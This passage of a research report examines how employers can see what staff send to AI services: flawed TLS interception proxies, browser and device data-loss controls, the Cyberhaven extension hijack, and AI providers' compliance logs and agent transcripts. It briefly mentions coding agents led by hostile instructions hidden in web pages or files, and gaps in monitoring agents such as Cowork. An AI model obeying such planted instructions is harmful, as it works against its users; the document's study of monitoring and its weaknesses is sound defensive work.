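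Administrators can improve the security of these products, but the traffic data suggests that many did not. Blue Coat's appliance earned the best grade in the laboratory. The researchers identified corporate middleboxes on the shopping sites by their headers, and Blue Coat's header was the most common. Yet 58% of the connections through middleboxes identified this way received an F. The appliances in use may have been older versions, or their administrators may have changed the settings for the worse. Durumeric and colleagues described the configuration of many of these products as confusing and poorly documented. On one Cisco device, the administrator had to type the permitted encryption methods into an unexplained text box.

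Vendors fixed some of the faults. After Durumeric and colleagues reported their findings in August 2016, Fortinet patched one of the known weaknesses within weeks. A10 had by then added a setup wizard that recommended safer encryption methods. One company refused to accept the report without a product serial number. Others did not answer, or argued that secure configuration was the customer's job.

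Waked and colleagues followed five of the products over two years and found mixed results. Microsoft's gateway did not check certificates in 2016 but did by 2018. Cisco's stopped offering obsolete ciphers, but its newest version accepted expired intermediate certificates (those that link a site's certificate to the root), which the previous version had rejected. WebTitan's fixed one vulnerability but restored support for SSL 3.0, a protocol from the 1990s. The researchers contacted six companies after their 2017 tests, and three replied. One of them, Netgate, which makes the pfSense firewall, said that it opposed interception on principle and offered it because customers asked.

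Trend Micro's case shows why a vendor's assurance is weak evidence. Trend Micro said in a bulletin on the US-CERT alert that it knew of no affected products. By March 2018, Waked and colleagues had found that the company's web gateway contained the shared root key and still offered RC4, an insecure cipher that browsers had already dropped.

Interception made 14% of the intercepted Cloudflare connections more secure. Most of these came from old versions of Internet Explorer and Safari, which still offered RC4 when the proxies did not. A company that had to keep such browsers for an old internal system could gain from a proxy with better encryption. This benefit shrinks as browsers update automatically, and it was always smaller than the harm. On the shopping sites, about six intercepted connections became less secure for every one that became more secure.

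### More recent tests of certificate checking

The newest laboratory results suggest that the basic checks have improved, at least in widely used software. *On the Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Processing in Transport Layer Security Interceptors* (Berbecaru, Sisinni and Simone, 2024) reports 2022 tests of two free proxies, Mitmproxy and Squid, and two antivirus packages, Kaspersky Total Security and ESET Smart Security. The researchers wrote scripts to generate 49 kinds of faulty or unusual certificate, but their web server would not start with two of them.

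Waked and colleagues found Squid inside most of the appliances they examined, so its behavior matters most here. Both Squid and Mitmproxy rejected certificates with a false signature, the wrong site name, an unknown issuer or a start date in the future. Kaspersky's product mostly warned the user and let the connection continue. ESET's often left the decision to the browser, which displayed a warning.

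All four products accepted some certificates that break the industry's rules, including one valid for fifty years when the limit was 398 days. This is a lapse, but an attacker would gain little from it unless a certificate authority had issued such a certificate.

The four products did worst on revocation. When someone steals a site's private key, the certificate authority revokes the certificate, and software should then stop trusting it. None of the four blocked a connection when it could not reach the service that lists revoked certificates. Only ESET's recognised a revoked certificate, and only with one of the two main brands of web server. In 2018, Waked and colleagues similarly found that only three of their 13 appliances checked for revocation.

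Browsers are not strict about revocation either, and Berbecaru and colleagues note that well-known TLS software often skips the check. But Chrome and Firefox carry their own lists of important revoked certificates, which they cannot apply to a certificate that the proxy has replaced. If an attacker stole the private key of an AI service, a browser connecting directly might reject the certificate while a proxy still accepted it. The attacker would need both the stolen key and a position between the proxy and the service, so this danger is narrower than that of a proxy that accepts any certificate.

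The test covered only default versions of four programs. A commercial appliance that contains Squid may behave differently, since its maker may have changed the settings or shipped an old version. Netgate partly attributed the 2017 findings to its reliance on Squid, which it did not fully control.

### What is known about cloud proxies

Most of the products in these tests were appliances that a company runs itself. Many employers now send their traffic to a vendor's cloud, and the tests barely covered those services. Durumeric and colleagues tested one, Forcepoint's, and gave it a C because it accepted the RC4 cipher. They asked Zscaler, a large cloud inspection vendor, for a trial but did not get one, so they examined traffic that reached Cloudflare from one of Zscaler's networks. They judged that the service would have earned a B at best. Its connections lacked forward secrecy, which keeps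 recorded traffic safe if someone later steals a server's long-term key.

Those observations date from 2016. Two years later the IETF published TLS 1.3, which drops RC4, export-grade ciphers and any key exchange without forward secrecy. A proxy cannot repeat those mistakes on a TLS 1.3 connection, but it can when a site supports only TLS 1.2. In a 2026 study of popular websites, Dubey and Varshney found that 15.7% of domains still relied on TLS 1.2. TLS 1.3 also does not make a proxy check certificates.

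There is good reason to expect cloud proxies to do better than the appliances of 2016, because a cloud vendor can fix a flaw for all its customers in one update, whereas an appliance stays vulnerable until its administrator installs the patch. But a flaw in a cloud proxy also exposes all its customers at once. None of the laboratory tests covered the gateways of the cloud vendors Cloudflare or Netskope, so this expectation is untested.

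The main evidence is therefore old. The traffic data comes from 2015 and 2016, the tests of corporate appliances from 2016 to 2018, and the certificate tests of general-purpose software from 2022. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (October 2026) still relies on the oldest data, citing the 2017 paper's range of 4 to 10% as its estimate of how much traffic is intercepted. The 58% figure for corporate middleboxes describes the equipment that passed traffic to a set of shopping sites in the summer of 2015, so it does not give the probability that an intercepted prompt is exposed today.

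All three teams also measured whether an attack was possible, not whether anyone had carried one out. To exploit these faults, an attacker would normally need a position on the network between the proxy and the website, such as control of a router. Getting that position is much harder than sending a fraudulent email. None of the teams tested connections to AI services.

An employer can still test how its own proxy behaves. US-CERT suggested using the public site badssl.com, which has pages with deliberately faulty certificates. A laptop that refuses one of those pages over a direct internet connection should also refuse it through the proxy. F5's argument about configuration makes this test more useful, because two customers of the same vendor may get different results.

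### The proxy as a target

A proxy would still be an attractive target for attackers even if its certificate checks and encryption were flawless. The US National Security Agency (NSA) explained why in an advisory, *Managing Risk from Transport Layer Security Inspection*. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced the advisory on 19 November 2019 in a notice titled *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory*. The NSA's own index lists a version dated 16 December.

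One of the NSA's concerns is the certificate authority inside the proxy. Every managed laptop trusts it, so an intruder who obtained its private key could sign convincing certificates for any website. Waked and colleagues found that most of the appliances they examined stored this key on disk without encryption, and in several cases any account on the machine could read it. Trend Micro's key was encrypted, but the researchers guessed the passphrase with a list of common English words.

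The risk can also outlast the product. Berbecaru and colleagues point out that the root certificate stays on the laptops when a licence expires or the company switches vendors. Such certificates are often valid for about ten years, and until someone removes them, the laptops keep trusting whatever the old key signs.

The NSA also warned that interception gathers decrypted traffic in one place. An intruder can then concentrate on a single device instead of breaking into many laptops or servers. A proxy installed to protect customer data decrypts the customer list when the manager pastes it into a chatbot, but it also decrypts the passwords and cookies of colleagues who never use AI.

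A proxy administrator with access to the decrypted traffic could also collect colleagues' passwords or read their messages, as could an outside attacker who took over the administrator's account.

For organisations that had decided to use interception, the NSA advised decrypting traffic only once on its way out, because a second inspection product adds nothing new and gives attackers another place to look. It recommended choosing products that independent evaluators had validated, controlling the certificate authority closely, giving administrators only the access they need, and having someone else audit what they do. US-CERT similarly told organisations to weigh the pros and cons carefully before installing such a product, and to verify that any they already had checked certificates properly.

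Durumeric and colleagues were stricter about antivirus software. They urged its makers to reconsider intercepting web traffic at all, since a program on the user's computer can already read the browser's memory and the files on disk. The argument doesn't apply to a network appliance, which can't read the text any other way, but it is relevant to employers who control both the device and the network, because they can choose where to read the text.

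### Post-quantum encryption

Interception can also remove a protection introduced since the main studies appeared, which guards against decryption by quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the key exchange that most TLS connections have relied on, the step in which browser and server agree on their shared secret. This matters before such a computer exists, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Medical records or the designs for a long-lived product may still be valuable by then, even if a customer list is not.

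The major browsers now offer a hybrid key exchange, which combines a conventional method with one designed to resist quantum computers, usually ML-KEM. An attacker would have to break both. But the browser's offer only reaches the proxy. The connection from the proxy to the website has this protection only if the proxy also offers the hybrid exchange and the website accepts it.

Dubey and Varshney (2026), in *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet*, found that 49.3% of 32,011 mostly popular domains supported the hybrid exchange. *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS* (2026) reports a much lower share, 9.11% of the web server addresses that responded to a scan. The two studies counted different things, and popular sites are more likely to use up-to-date hosting companies. The higher figure is probably the better guide to the visits employees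 make. On sites that support the hybrid exchange, a proxy without it removes protection the browser would otherwise have had.

Some interception products prevented connections from using post-quantum encryption. Palo Alto Networks' *Traceability and Control of Post-Quantum Cryptography in Decryption* describes the company's firewalls as of late 2023, which could not decrypt traffic protected in this way. When a connection matched a decryption rule, the firewall therefore prevented the browser and the site from agreeing on a post-quantum method. The company presented this as a safeguard against misuse of encryption that its customers could not inspect.

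Fortinet's firewalls also used to downgrade the hybrid exchange, which made sites that required it unreachable. According to Fortinet's *Hybrid PQC support in proxy mode SSL deep inspection*, the firewalls now support it in full proxy mode. Fortinet staff member pjang documented a known issue with the alternative, flow-based inspection, that affected Chrome 131, Edge 131, Firefox 132 and all later versions of these browsers.

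Cloud vendors have mostly added support for post-quantum key exchange since 2025. Cloudflare's gateway, which the company says gained support in 2025, uses it on both sides if the website supports it. Skyhigh Security's cloud service turned the hybrid exchange on by default for all inspected traffic in June 2025, according to its *Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC) for Secure Web Gateway Cloud*. Zscaler announced support in February 2026, and both it and Cloudflare claim to have been first. Netskope's support is still in beta, and customers must ask the support team to enable it, according to its *Post-Quantum Cryptography Support*.

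A cloud proxy that supports post-quantum key exchange can improve on a direct connection to a website that doesn't. The stretch from the laptop to the vendor is then protected, which helps an employee on a café's Wi-Fi, where recording traffic is easiest. The stretch from the vendor to the website still lacks that protection.

Dubey and Varshney found no site with a post-quantum certificate, so a future quantum computer could forge a site's identity whether or not a proxy intercepts the traffic. Forging a certificate later wouldn't expose past connections, however, so traffic recorded today is at risk only if its key exchange is weak.

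All the information on how proxies handle the hybrid exchange comes from vendors. An administrator can look up what a product supports, but whether that support is switched on depends on the version, the inspection mode and sometimes a request to the support desk.

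## Controls in the browser and on the device

An employer that controls its staff's laptops can check their prompts before the browser encrypts them, so it doesn't have to decrypt any traffic. The browser still connects directly to chatgpt.com and verifies the real certificate itself, which avoids the faults that researchers found in interception proxies. Encrypted Client Hello doesn't prevent these checks, because the browser has the address of the site it is loading.

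The employer has to trust the checking software, which can read much of what employees do in the browser. Some products also send a copy of the text to another company.

### Where the software runs

A managed browser is an ordinary browser, such as Chrome or Edge, that follows the employer's settings. It can detect when someone pastes text, uploads a file or opens a site, and can delay the action while it runs a check. These checks are built into the browser, and the IT department turns them on from a web console.

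A browser extension adds checks that the browser lacks. GAT Labs sells one that monitors what people type, paste, upload and download on every site they visit. Such an extension needs permission to read all those pages, including those unrelated to AI.

A company browser is a separate browser that the employer provides for work, with its own rules built in. The employer can allow access to company systems only through that browser, which is useful for contractors and private laptops, where the employer doesn't control the rest of the machine. Microsoft Edge works similarly on devices that the employer doesn't manage. The user signs in to a work profile, a separate set of accounts and settings, and the employer's rules apply only in that profile.

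A device agent (unrelated to AI agents) is a monitoring program that runs in the background with high privileges. Depending on the product, it can track which programs are running, which files they open, what they connect to and what is on the clipboard. Some also record keystrokes or screens, which privacy and employment law restricts in many places. A program outside the browser can't easily detect what is happening inside a web page, so vendors often pair a device agent with a browser extension. Microsoft requires both for most of the functions its data protection suite, Purview, offers for third-party AI sites.

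### One paste, step by step

Suppose the company manages Chrome and pays for Chrome Enterprise Premium, the edition that includes data loss prevention (DLP). When the sales manager pastes the customer list into ChatGPT, Chrome intercepts the paste and checks whether the employer has set it to scan text pasted into that site. The employer can also set a minimum length below which Chrome doesn't scan pastes.

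If the paste qualifies, Chrome must upload the text to Google Cloud for analysis, according to *Configure Chrome Enterprise Premium DLP Templates* (Rafa, 2026), a post by a community manager on Google's Android Enterprise forum. Google's service then compares the text with the employer's rules.

Google's *Set Chrome Enterprise connector policies for Chrome Enterprise Premium* describes a setting that determines what the manager sees during the scan. Chrome can put the text on the page at once and scan it in parallel, or hold it back until the scan has finished. With the first option, the manager notices nothing, but the text may reach ChatGPT before the result comes back. With the second, the employer must also decide whether Chrome blocks or allows the paste when the scan fails, for instance because the network is down.

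If a rule matches, Chrome can block the paste and show a message, show a warning but allow the paste, or log the event silently. The employer can let people override a warning by typing a reason, which administrators can read later.

File uploads go through much the same steps. Chrome scans up to 10 MB of text in a file, and reads text inside images only if the employer has turned on character recognition. It cannot scan password-protected files or files larger than 50 MB, so the employer chooses whether to allow or block them.

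Edge appears to check later, when the user tries to send the prompt. In a demonstration by Michael Whitehouse on a managed Windows 11 laptop, Edge evaluated the text at that point, blocked it if it contained protected information, and reported the event to Purview. Checking then covers typed text as well as pasted text.

A check can run outside a vendor's cloud. GAT Labs says its rules run locally, on the customer's own infrastructure, using patterns the customer defines. That keeps the text being checked away from one more company, but pattern matching alone will probably miss sensitive material with no fixed format, such as a strategy memo. Microsoft's page on Edge mentions that the browser connects to Microsoft's services to get policy updates and apply protections, but it doesn't specify whether the text leaves the laptop for the check.

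### Chrome's rules for AI sites

Rafa lists nine new rule templates in Chrome, three of them for unapproved AI use. One logs visits to AI sites, another restricts pasting on them, and the third blocks AI sites that the employer hasn't approved, except Google's own Gemini. Google added the templates partly because administrators did not know which rules to set up first.

An employer can also write its own rules. Google lists the browser actions that can trigger a scan: uploading or downloading a file, pasting, printing and visiting a web address. Typing is not on the list, so if the manager typed a customer's name and complaint into ChatGPT, the scan for pasted text would not run, though a rule against visiting the site would still apply.

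Chrome can take into account where the text came from, which a network proxy cannot detect. One of Google's examples is a rule that blocks anyone from pasting text copied from Gmail. Chrome can identify the source address if the customer list was copied from a web page in the same browser profile. If the list came from a desktop spreadsheet program, Chrome can detect only that it was on the computer's clipboard.

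Chrome's rules can depend on which account the user has open, but only if it is a Google account. An employer could therefore allow the company's Gemini accounts and block personal ones. On chatgpt.com, the rules cannot distinguish the company workspace from a private account, so the employer would still need a decrypting proxy that adds OpenAI's header.

### Edge's rules for AI sites

Microsoft calls an AI app managed when employees sign in with their work account through Entra, its sign-in system, and unmanaged when they use the app without Entra. An employer can therefore treat its own workspace and a private account differently, provided that the workspace uses Entra.

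For unmanaged AI apps, Edge can allow or block text and file uploads, and it logs the event either way. When Microsoft announced the feature in March 2025, it said the protection covered text typed directly into an AI prompt, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. The first apps covered included ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

Microsoft's current list has 21 entries, including Grok, Perplexity and Meta AI but not Claude. Rules apply only to the apps the administrator selects, and some apps have two entries, so selecting "Qwen Chat" but not "QwenAI" may leave a gap. Microsoft also warns that some apps, such as Runway and Meta AI, intermittently send encoded content to changing addresses, which can interfere with enforcement.

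The rules for unmanaged apps work only on Windows 10 and 11 computers that the employer manages with Intune, Microsoft's device management service. On a Mac, Edge can apply rules to the company's own workspace but not to a private ChatGPT account. On the Windows computers, when an employer blocks sensitive prompts to an app, the settings also stop people from opening that app in browsers where the rule doesn't apply, so they have to use Edge.

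The device agent and extension also apply some checks in other browsers. One of Microsoft's ready-made policies covers pasting and uploading to AI sites in Edge, Chrome and Firefox. It applies to users whom Microsoft's software has rated as an elevated risk, and lets them override the block.

### What the employer records and keeps

With default settings, an employer learns little about AI use from managed Chrome. The employer has to turn on event reporting, and Google's *Manage Chrome Enterprise reporting connectors* lists the default events as malware transfers, reused passwords and visits to unsafe sites. Only Premium customers can get events about sensitive data, and they must also write rules or adopt the templates. But when an employer connects Chrome to Google's security operations product, Google turns on every event type, including a log of the web addresses that people visit.

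When a DLP rule matches, Chrome's log can show who pasted, on which device, on which site, where the text came from and whether Chrome blocked the paste, but no field in the log holds the pasted text. Google's *Chrome log events* also lists a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content. Nobody can recover the text of a long document from its hash, but an investigator with a copy of the document can check whether it matches the hash.

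The employer can choose to keep part of the text elsewhere. This option was off by default when Google (2023) introduced it. Once an administrator turns it on, Google stores the words that triggered the rule, with up to 100 characters on either side, for 180 days. The option covers Chrome and Google's email and file services. If a rule looks for email addresses and the customer list has one on each line, the stored fragments could reproduce much of the list, up to 50 KB per event.

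Google lets only administrators with a particular privilege read the fragments, and it logs who looked. A top-level administrator can remove the text from the log.

According to Google's *Investigate & take action on suspicious files*, an employer can save copies of flagged uploads, downloads and printed pages in its own cloud storage, but not pasted text. Google advises customers to delete the copies automatically, for example after 30 days, and warns that a loosely defined rule can save a great many files.

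Microsoft offers a much fuller record. By default, its collection policies keep only the sensitive information they detect in prompts and answers. An employer can choose to capture all detected prompts and answers, but not the contents of uploaded files. The captured text goes into the employee's work mailbox, where company lawyers can search for it and export it. Only members of a specific administrator group can read it in Purview.

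| | Chrome Enterprise Premium | Edge with Purview |
|---|---|---|
| Record of a rule match | User, device, site, source of the text, outcome | The activity, whether Edge allowed or blocked it, sensitive information found |
| Text the employer can choose to keep | The match and up to 100 characters on either side, for 180 days | Full prompts and answers, in the employee's mailbox |
| Files the employer can choose to keep | Flagged uploads, downloads and printouts | Not part of prompt capture |

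Full capture helps a company that must keep records, such as a bank. Microsoft recommends it broadly, and its *Deploy Collection Policies for AI Interaction Locations* says collection policies should cover every AI service in use so that the organisation has a complete record. But if an employee asks ChatGPT about a medical symptom from a work laptop, the question may then end up in a searchable company archive.

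### What these checks miss

Checks in the browser cover only that browser. Chrome's checks don't work when the manager uses Firefox or Chrome's private Incognito windows, though the employer can disable Incognito. Google supports the checks only on Windows, Mac, Linux and ChromeOS, not on phones. A prompt that the manager types into ChatGPT's desktop app doesn't pass through the browser, and a personal laptop doesn't have the employer's software unless its owner agrees to install it.

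Browser checks also miss the developer's coding agent because it runs in the terminal. A device agent can detect that the coding agent is running and which files it opens.

Vendors have only recently begun to use that position. Shteinberg (2026) writes in *The next frontier in endpoint security* that most security teams cannot see what local AI agents do, because the agents run as ordinary programs. The post announced a Microsoft product meant to address this, so the claim also served as advertising. The preview version finds more than 20 kinds of AI agents and related programs on managed Windows and Mac computers. It shows which user each one runs under and whether it can act without asking for approval.

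For Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, Microsoft's software can also block malicious activity as it happens. This protection is meant to stop agents that follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file. It probably wouldn't stop a coding agent from sending source code to its provider while fixing a bug, because the agent is working as designed. The employer would still learn that the agent was there, which most network logs don't show. *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (Miller, 2026), an outside analysis, describes the range of protected agents as narrow but important.

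This account of Chrome and Edge relies on what their makers have published, without an independent test. Google's and Microsoft's documentation describes what the controls should do but gives no test results, and Whitehouse's demonstration shows how Edge's control operates but does not measure how often it works. The number of real leaks the rules would catch depends on the error rates of the classifiers, the software that decides which text is sensitive.

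### A copy for the monitoring vendor

When Chrome checks text in the cloud, it sends the customer list to Google for analysis before it can block the list from reaching ChatGPT. Even when the block works, the employer has given a copy of the list to another company.

The scan adds little risk for a company that keeps its email and documents with Google, because that company already trusts Google with its customer list. For a company that keeps its files elsewhere, the scan adds Google to the outside firms that handle its data. Google lets customers choose a region, such as the United States or Europe, in which to store the scans. That helps with rules about where data may go, but Google still handles the data.

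The stored copies are a longer-lasting risk than the scan. Cloudflare encrypts its stored prompt logs with the employer's key, while Microsoft protects captured prompts mainly by limiting which administrators may read them. In either case, the archive gathers in one place the material the employer considered most sensitive, so the flagged prompts could be more useful to a thief than the same number of ordinary chats.

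Checking text locally avoids the copy made by the scan, and logging events without the text avoids the archive. Without the text, though, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a flagged paste was a real leak or a false alarm, which is the reason Google gives for storing fragments.

### The Cyberhaven compromise

Monitoring software can give attackers a way in. Cyberhaven, a data protection company, sells a browser extension that tracks what employees send by email, to AI tools and to other web applications. At Christmas 2024, attackers published a malicious version, which customers' browsers installed automatically.

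The attack began on 24 December with an email that appeared to come from Google and warned that the extension was at risk of removal from the Chrome Web Store (TechTarget, *Dozens of Chrome extensions hacked in threat campaign*). Cyberhaven (2024) reported that an employee followed the link to a genuine Google page and authorised an app called "Privacy Policy Extension". The account had multi-factor authentication and Google's strongest protection programme, but Google did not ask for a second factor, and the attackers never needed the password. The app's permissions were enough to publish a new version of the extension.

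The attackers copied the clean extension, added malicious code and uploaded it, and it passed the Chrome Web Store's security review. *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024), a statement by the company's chief executive, reports that the code was active from 1:32 a.m. on 25 December to 2:50 a.m. on 26 December (UTC), a little over 25 hours. The Record's *Cyber startup employee hacked to distribute malicious Chrome extension* gives more than 30 hours, but Ting's times are more specific. Cyberhaven notified affected customers about ten hours after it detected the attack.

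Nobody outside Cyberhaven seems to know how many people were affected. The extension had more than 400,000 users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024), but the true number is probably lower, since only browsers that updated during those 25 hours, most of which fell on Christmas Day, received the malicious version. Cyberhaven said only that this version had reached a portion of its customers.

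The code targeted Facebook accounts, especially those of advertisers. When a logged-in user visited Facebook, it collected the access token (a string that lets software act as the user), details of business and advertising accounts, and cookies, and sent them to the attackers' server. Ting initially warned that the attackers had also sought logins to AI platforms. Cyberhaven's *Additional data recently discovered via telemetry gathered by our 24.10.6 extension* (2025) reported that a few machines had received a configuration file with ChatGPT addresses, but that this file prevented the code from sending anything. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton reached the same conclusion.

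The company said that file was on 0.0002% of the affected machines. Even if all 400,000 users had been affected, that would be less than one machine, so the percentage is presumably an error.

Neither Cyberhaven nor the press reported that the attackers took prompts or company documents. This seems to have been the attackers' choice rather than a limit of the software, because the code fetched its target from their server and they could have named another website in place of Facebook. Cyberhaven noted public reports that some other extensions in the campaign targeted ChatGPT.

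Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that Booz Allen Hamilton identified over 30 other extensions, with more than 2.6 million users in total, that the attackers might have compromised in the same campaign. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told Reuters that these included AI and VPN extensions, and guessed that the attackers had not singled out Cyberhaven (Satter and Vicens, 2024, *Hackers hijack a wide range of companies' Chrome extensions, experts say*).

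The studies of interception proxies tested whether an attack was possible. In Cyberhaven's case, attackers did take over a monitoring product, without breaking any encryption. The automatic updates that let a vendor fix a flaw in every browser within hours also delivered the attackers' code. One incident doesn't show how often such takeovers happen. Controls built into Chrome or Edge don't depend on an extra extension, but Microsoft's checks in Chrome and Firefox do.

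Cyberhaven has since stopped employees from authorising outside apps without a security review, and its security team now receives notice of every new version of the extension in the Chrome Web Store. The company also planned to host the extension itself, have its device agent verify that the extension was genuine, and let customers control when they install updates. It said the store gave it few controls and did not let it sign its own extension.

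## Logs kept by the AI provider

When a chat takes place in a company workspace, the employer can get records of it from the AI provider without decrypting any traffic or installing anything on the laptop. The records also cover prompts that bypass the office network and the managed browser, such as those typed on a private phone at home, as long as the employee has signed in to the workspace.

An administrator can view the records in a dashboard or download them as a file. For continuous monitoring, the administrator creates a key for the provider's compliance API and gives it to the company's security software, which fetches new records at intervals. Many security vendors sell ready-made connections to these APIs.

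### Usage totals, event logs and full content

Usage totals show how much employees use an AI service, but not what they do with it. According to OpenAI's *Governance*, the dashboard for Codex, the company's coding agent, shows how many people used it each day, and a separate interface can break the daily figures down by person. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes similar figures for Claude. These totals help a company decide whether its subscriptions are worth the money.

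Event logs record who did what and when, but not the text of chats. Owners of an Anthropic Enterprise workspace can download a log of the past 180 days, with entries for signing in, creating or deleting a chat, and uploading a file. Chats appear only as identifiers. Anthropic says the export leaves out chat titles, but its list of events includes one for renaming a chat, which contains the new name.

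Full content means the prompts, the answers and the files themselves.

Suppose the sales manager uploads the customer list to the company's Claude workspace. The usage totals would count one more active user. The event log would show that this manager uploaded a file at 2:03. Only the full content would show that the file was a customer list.

Anthropic's main event log used to include file names, which can reveal much about a file's contents. Since 24 September 2026 the log has left them out, even for older events, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. An administrator now needs the same permission to see a file's name as to read chats.

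### OpenAI's Compliance Platform

OpenAI launched its compliance interface in July 2024 (OpenAI, *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*, 2024). It gave customers their employees' chats, uploaded files and "memories", the notes that ChatGPT keeps about a user from one chat to the next. In December 2025 OpenAI made the interface part of a wider service that also supplies logs of sign-ins, administrators' actions and Codex use.

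Only ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces can use the service. A workspace owner or an administrator can grant access to individual categories of data, such as sign-in logs, but only an owner can grant access to the text of conversations.

The logs go back 30 days. A company that wants a longer record has to download them continuously and store them itself. If it learns in June that someone leaked a document in March, it will have the March logs only if it was already downloading them at the time.

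Employees can lock a chat in ChatGPT with a PIN, but the lock works only inside ChatGPT. Messages from locked chats still appear in the logs, so the PIN does not protect them from the employer.

OpenAI released a new system for conversation logs on 5 March 2026 and removed the old route on 5 June. Any monitoring product that had not switched by then would have stopped receiving chats through the old route. OpenAI's help page lists fourteen vendors with ready-made connections but names only Relativity, which makes software for legal document searches, as supporting the new system. The page may be out of date, because documentation from Elastic, another vendor on the list, describes importing conversation messages through the new system. Customers may want to check that their monitoring product still receives chats.

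The platform also logs Codex use, including the prompts, the answers, the user and the model. Enkrypt AI, a security vendor whose product reads these logs, says they include Codex's calls to outside tools, whether the developer works in a terminal, a code editor or a browser. The logs don't cover software that a company's developers build on OpenAI's models. They also leave out Codex sessions that sign in with an API key rather than a ChatGPT account, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (2026), a guide on a personal website.

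### Anthropic's Compliance API

Anthropic separates event logs from full content and requires different permissions for each. The event log, called the Activity Feed, is available to customers of Claude Enterprise, the version for staff, and of the Claude Platform, which developers use to call Claude models from their own programs. An example entry in Anthropic's *Compliance API* gives the time, the user's email address, network address and browser, and that the user started a chat, but includes no prompt or answer.

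To read chats and files through the Compliance API, an Enterprise customer needs a key with a specific permission for user data. Only the Primary Owner, the highest role in a workspace, can switch the API on. According to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, the Primary Owner can also create a single key that covers every organisation the company has linked together, while other owners can create keys only for their own organisation.

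Anthropic keeps Enterprise chats indefinitely unless a user deletes them or the employer sets a retention period, which must be at least 30 days. After a user deletes a chat, the Compliance API still returns a record that it existed, with the date of deletion, but not its text (*Compliance API 常见问题*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's FAQ). A company legally required to keep its communications therefore has to copy chats into its own archive before they are deleted.

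The API returns conversations and, through a beta feature added on 15 October 2026, the standing instructions that each employee has saved for Claude. Employees may well mention personal circumstances there, such as a disability that affects how they want answers laid out, without expecting an administrator to read them.

### How agents came to be recorded

Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, reads and edits files in folders that the user connects. Anthropic released a preview on 12 January 2026 and had included Cowork in its Enterprise subscription by 12 February, according to its *Release notes*. Unlike ordinary chats, Cowork sessions left no record that an administrator could retrieve centrally.

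According to an archived copy of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* from 27 March 2026, Cowork activity did not appear in the audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. Conversations were stored on each user's computer, where administrators could not manage or export them. Anthropic advised companies that needed an audit trail not to enable Cowork for regulated work, but it switched Cowork on by default, so an owner had to turn it off. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* describes the missing records as the university's most critical concern and the main reason for keeping Cowork disabled.

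Anthropic filled the gap in August. On 3 August the API began to return Cowork sessions started on the web or a phone, and on 11 August it added sessions on users' own machines, both in Cowork and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both additions left beta on 26 August. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* treats Claude Code's earlier absence from the API as part of the same gap. Enterprise customers had therefore been able to use Cowork for about six months without a central record of what it read or wrote.

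Anthropic doesn't add sessions that ended before recording began, so that gap is permanent. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* notes that the older, downloadable audit log contains no Cowork events, so an administrator who relied on that file alone might conclude that nobody used Cowork.

### What an agent transcript shows

When Claude Code runs on a developer's laptop, it sends each request to Anthropic's servers, which store it. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* gives an example from Cowork, which Anthropic records in the same way. In the example, a user asks the agent to fix a failing test. The next entry shows the agent asking to read the test file, and the one after contains text from the file. In the last entry, the agent explains what it changed.

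When a developer uses an agent, the transcript is probably the best record available to the employer. The developer may not know which files the agent sent, but the transcript shows each file it asked to read and the text that was returned. The API cuts each item to 10,000 bytes unless the customer asks for more, up to about a megabyte. Images and PDFs appear only as placeholders, so the record of a scanned contract would show that there was an image but not what it contained.

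The transcript records what reached Anthropic, not everything that happened on the laptop. That is the right scope for studying leakage to the provider. The transcript is less useful if the agent ran a command that sent a file to another website, because it would show the command and any output, but not the transfer itself.

Some entries are weaker evidence than others. When a program sends Anthropic an earlier answer attributed to Claude, the transcript marks it as unverified if Anthropic cannot match it to an answer it recorded. Other messages appear empty, with the label "not captured". Anthropic uses this label both for text it never stored and for text it withholds under its data policies, so the customer cannot tell which is the case.

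The transcripts can contain unmasked passwords, web addresses and personal data, and Anthropic advises customers to treat them as sensitive. It stores transcripts from users' machines for six years unless the customer has set its own retention period. The maximum is 30 days for customers that have switched on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Six years of unmasked transcripts give an intruder much more to take than 30 days' worth, but under OpenAI's 30-day limit, evidence may disappear before anyone looks for it.

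### Telemetry from the agent itself

Companies can also have Claude's agents stream events to their own systems in OpenTelemetry, an open format for monitoring software. Cowork can report each tool it uses, whether the user approved the action and, if the company allows it, the prompt text and the paths of files it reads. These event streams were the main substitute while the Compliance API did not cover Cowork, although Anthropic warned on its March page that they did not replace audit logging.

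Current versions of the desktop app send only metadata by default, but the metadata always includes the user's email address and the paths of connected folders. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* warns that some older versions also send prompts and answers unless the company has set a policy against it. A company could therefore have stored its employees' prompts while believing it was collecting only metadata.

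### What the records leave out

The most important gaps concern how people sign in and which company runs the model. Anthropic doesn't give a company the text that its own software sends to Claude through the Claude Platform. Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026), which announced the platform's Activity Feed in March, explains that the feed records events such as the creation of an API key, but not what users and the model exchange.

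Anthropic's transcripts do not include Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds, which also offer Claude models. They also leave out sessions that sign in with a Claude Platform key, sessions that run in the cloud instead of on the user's machine, and sessions under a zero data retention agreement, in which the provider agrees not to store the content.

What the employer can see of a coding agent's use therefore depends on which account or key the agent uses, which the developer may never think about. If the agent is signed in with the company's Enterprise account, the employer can read the transcript. If it uses the company's own Claude Platform key, the company pays for the use but gets no text from the API. If it uses the developer's private subscription, the employer gets nothing.

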